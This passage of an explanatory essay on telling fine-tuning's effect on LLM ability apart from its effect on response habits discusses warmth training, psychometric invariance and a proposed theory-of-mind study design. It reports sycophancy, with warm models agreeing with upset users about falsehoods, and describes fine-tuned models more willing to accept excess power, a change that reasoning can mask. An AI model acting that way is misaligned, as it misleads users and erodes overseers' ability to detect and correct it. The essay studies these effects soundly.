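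The researchers ruled out several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Refusals can't explain the increase either, because the researchers left them out of the analysis, except on conspiracy theories, where refusing counted as correct. They also trained some of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, and the error rates of these models ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the originals'. The version published in Nature, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), adds GPT-4o to this last check.

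The warm models may still have known the right answers. A model that does well on MMLU but agrees with a sad user that the Earth is flat has probably changed its disposition more than its knowledge. The stable benchmark scores are some evidence that most of the models kept their general capability. But a developer who relied on those scores would have missed that the models had become less accurate in conversation.

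For theory of mind, the evidence from such benchmarks is even more indirect. MMLU tests broad knowledge, so a model could get worse at tracking what Sally saw and still score about the same. Standard theory-of-mind tests also leave out the situations in which warmth did the most harm. The story about the new curtains, for example, doesn't include a user message like "I'm so upset. I'm sure Lisa knew they were new." Adding such messages to some items would show whether a model still reports what it infers when the user would prefer another answer.

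An older comparison shows how averages can hide changes. For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams to the base version of GPT-4 and to the version trained with human feedback. The base version averaged 73.7 percent and the trained version 74.0 percent, and OpenAI concluded that this training doesn't substantially alter a base model's capability.

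Scores on individual exams changed much more. They rose from 51.7 to 63.3 percent on a chemistry olympiad and from 57.5 to 67.5 percent on the quantitative part of a graduate admission test, but fell from 90.9 to 84.1 percent on the writing part of the SAT. Some of this could be chance, since the chemistry scores match 31 and 38 correct answers out of 60. Exams this short can't show whether the training changed a particular ability, and none of them tested theory of mind. OpenAI also found it hard to compare the written answers fairly, because its method probably favored the model that was better at following instructions.

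### Does an item measure the same thing in both versions?

Psychologists who compare groups of people check whether a test measures the same thing in each group. An arithmetic test with long word problems, for example, may partly measure reading ability in people who are still learning the language. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores regardless of group. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) writes this condition as

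F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

where F is the distribution of the score x, w is the trait and v is the respondent's place in the population. Once we know the trait, knowing who the respondent is should not change the scores we expect.

The same problem can affect a single item, which psychologists call differential item functioning. A simple model of test answers is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the respondent's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The item functions differently if b depends on the group. Suppose a base model and its tuned version have the same ability, but the tuned version is reluctant to say what someone "knows", which raises the difficulty of such items by 1. Where the base model has a 50 percent chance of being right, the tuned version has only a 27 percent chance.

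*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tested models on translated benchmarks and found that difficulty shifted significantly from English for 48 percent of the items in MGSM, a set of math problems, and 32 percent of those in MMLU. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. Even a faithful translation can therefore make a question easier or harder for reasons that have little to do with mathematical ability or knowledge.

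*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that in earlier studies of personality tests, models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers didn't group into the five traits found in people. The major models refused nearly 30 percent of the time on standard human scales. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* concludes that either models lack a human-like personality or the tests don't measure it in them.

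None of these studies compares base models with tuned ones, and doing so would be hard. Estimating an item's difficulty for a group takes many respondents, but a base model and its tuned version are only two. Even the 41 models that Trott and colleagues tested would be a small sample by the standards of psychology.

The method also can't detect a habit that affects all items equally, because it looks for items that are unusually hard compared with the rest. If tuning made a model equally reluctant to answer every question about minds, the model would just look less able, so researchers still need to measure refusals and the commitment threshold directly.

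With only two versions, a simpler check is to group the items by wording. If a tuned model loses points when asked what Lisa "knows" but not when asked what she "probably knows", the loss probably comes from the wording rather than a weaker grasp of the story.

### A design that would separate ability from habit

A convincing study would compare versions of one model from different stages of training. The usual comparison, between a base model and its released chat version, can't separate the effects of the many changes made in between. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) points out that Meta's training after pretraining includes instruction tuning, human feedback, safety filtering and work on output format, and that Meta doesn't release the intermediate versions. OLMo 2 would be a better choice because researchers have already tested it at several stages.

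| Version | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Base model | The starting point |
| Tuned model | Shows the combined effect of tuning |
| Altered copy of the tuned model, for example warmer or less likely to refuse | Shows the effect of changing one disposition |
| Control copy, trained for as long on the same conversations in a neutral style | Shows the effect of extra training as such |
| Weakened copy, trained to make mistakes about beliefs | Shows whether the test can detect a real loss |

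The control copy matters because even training on harmless data can change a model. After Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on correct medical advice, the model's refusal rate for harmful requests, measured with reasoning switched off, fell by 31 points.

Each version of the model would answer every item as a plain completion, a plain question and a question in a chat template. With only one format, a base model's score can be close to meaningless. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, human markers gave the two base models less than 3 percent of the points because the models' answers rarely contained the required analysis.

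In a test item, Nadia could put her keys in a drawer before Tom moves them to a shelf. Nadia watches him in half of the stories and is outside in the other half. The model has to say whether Nadia thinks the keys are in the drawer. Because the correct answer is "yes" as often as "no", the researcher can separately measure sensitivity, using d′, and a preference for one answer, using c.

As a control, each story would also have a factual question of similar length, such as whether the keys were in the drawer before Tom came in. Showing that the change in the belief score is within five points of the change in the fact score takes about twice as many questions of each kind as showing that one score is stable, if the two changes are unrelated. If 20 percent of answers differ before and after fine-tuning, that is about 1,370 questions of each kind.

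The researcher would score each item both by log-probability and from a written answer. For the written answers, they would report how often the model answered separately from how often its answers were correct. They would compare accuracy only on items that the model answered both before and after fine-tuning.

The ability can be called unchanged in all three formats only if all three equivalence tests succeed. If each test has an 80 percent chance of success and the results are independent, the joint chance is only 51 percent. Raising the joint chance to 80 percent would take about 960 independent items instead of 685.

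### Can the test detect a real loss?

A study that finds no change should also show that it would have detected one if it had occurred. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that a measurement too insensitive to detect an effect gives the same result as when there is no effect. Before testing any models, its researchers simulated their main measure once with no effect and once with an effect of known size.

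Researchers can also check whether a test detects a loss of ability by deliberately weakening copies of a real model. They could fine-tune the copies on stories in which all the factual answers are right but some answers about beliefs ignore what the character saw, raising the share of such answers from one copy to the next. The most useful copy would score slightly further below the original than the margin allows, for example seven points below when the margin is five, because almost any test would detect a loss of 40 points.

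The size of the loss needs its own check on separate items. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) describes a test of its measurement on two deliberately damaged versions of a model. The measurement detected both and ranked them correctly, but the researcher's predictions of how much worse they would be were off by about a factor of two.

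Kaplan used this approach to study dispositions. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The copies were then asked unrelated questions about whether they would accept more resources or power than a task needed. The copy trained only on harmful answers declined 12 points less often than the one trained only on correct answers, so the test could detect a change.

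Switching on a model's reasoning can hide a change caused by fine-tuning. With reasoning off, the copy trained on 75 percent harmful answers declined 30 points less often than the copy trained on correct answers, but with reasoning on, the difference was within three points. Just 256 tokens of reasoning hid about four fifths of the change.

A ceiling effect is part of the explanation, since with reasoning even the copy trained on correct answers declined about 97 percent of the time. But a ceiling alone couldn't hide a 30-point change. The three-point bound also leaves out differences between servers, which reached about three points.

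Letting a model reason before it answers could hide a change in theory of mind. After fine-tuning, the model might no longer track a character's belief as it reads, but still work it out when it can reason first. Its scores would then drop only when it was tested without reasoning. Since the results in each setting would be correct only for that setting, the study needs to test both.

### How much help is enough?

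A fair comparison gives every version the same chance to show what it can do, but if a gap remains, a better prompt might still close it. When Steele and colleagues tested base models, solved examples barely helped, but a scaffold closed the gap.

Giving a model more help to show an ability can also teach it that ability. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training after pretraining as mostly a way to draw out a base model's potential. But *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to a model still in pretraining. The model then solved more math problems, both on its first attempt and within 32 attempts. The researchers interpreted this as evidence that the training had expanded what the model could do. It is hard to say that a model already had an ability if bringing it out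 took thousands of training examples.

A claim that fine-tuning left the ability unchanged is best limited to a stated amount of help. Before the study, the researcher can set several levels of help, such as none, four solved examples, and a scaffold that explains the steps without pointing to the answer. The researcher then makes the same number of attempts to find a good prompt for each version of the model, using stories that don't appear in the final test.

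The scores at each level of help are more informative than the highest score alone. Suppose the tuned model scores 85 percent without help and 88 percent with the scaffold, while an altered copy scores 70 and 87 percent. The copy can still solve the items, but it needs help that the tuned model didn't. If the copy scores 70 percent at every level, a loss of ability becomes more likely, although an untested prompt might raise the score.

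Testing every version with the same prompts and scaffolds prevents a researcher from trying 50 prompts on the version they expect to do well and only one on the other. It doesn't give every version ideal conditions, because a scaffold may suit one version better than another.

### What about the behavior that users see?

People who use a chatbot don't add scaffolds to their messages, so an equivalence test that gives the model a lot of help may be a poor guide to their experience. Test scores can also be poor predictors of behavior. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 17 models on human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match the models' behavior in realistic tasks, and in some cases models with better scores behaved worse.

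It would also help to run a second equivalence test on the model's default behavior, with the system prompt, length limit and reasoning setting that users get. This test would count refusals and unhelpful hedges as failures. Some of the items should be conversations, such as tutoring sessions, in which nobody asks the model what the other person believes.

A new release can pass one test and fail the other. If it passes with help but its default score falls by ten points, the developer can say that the ability survived fine-tuning, but not that the product is as good at understanding its users as before. If it passes only the default test, a change in response habits may be hiding a loss of ability.
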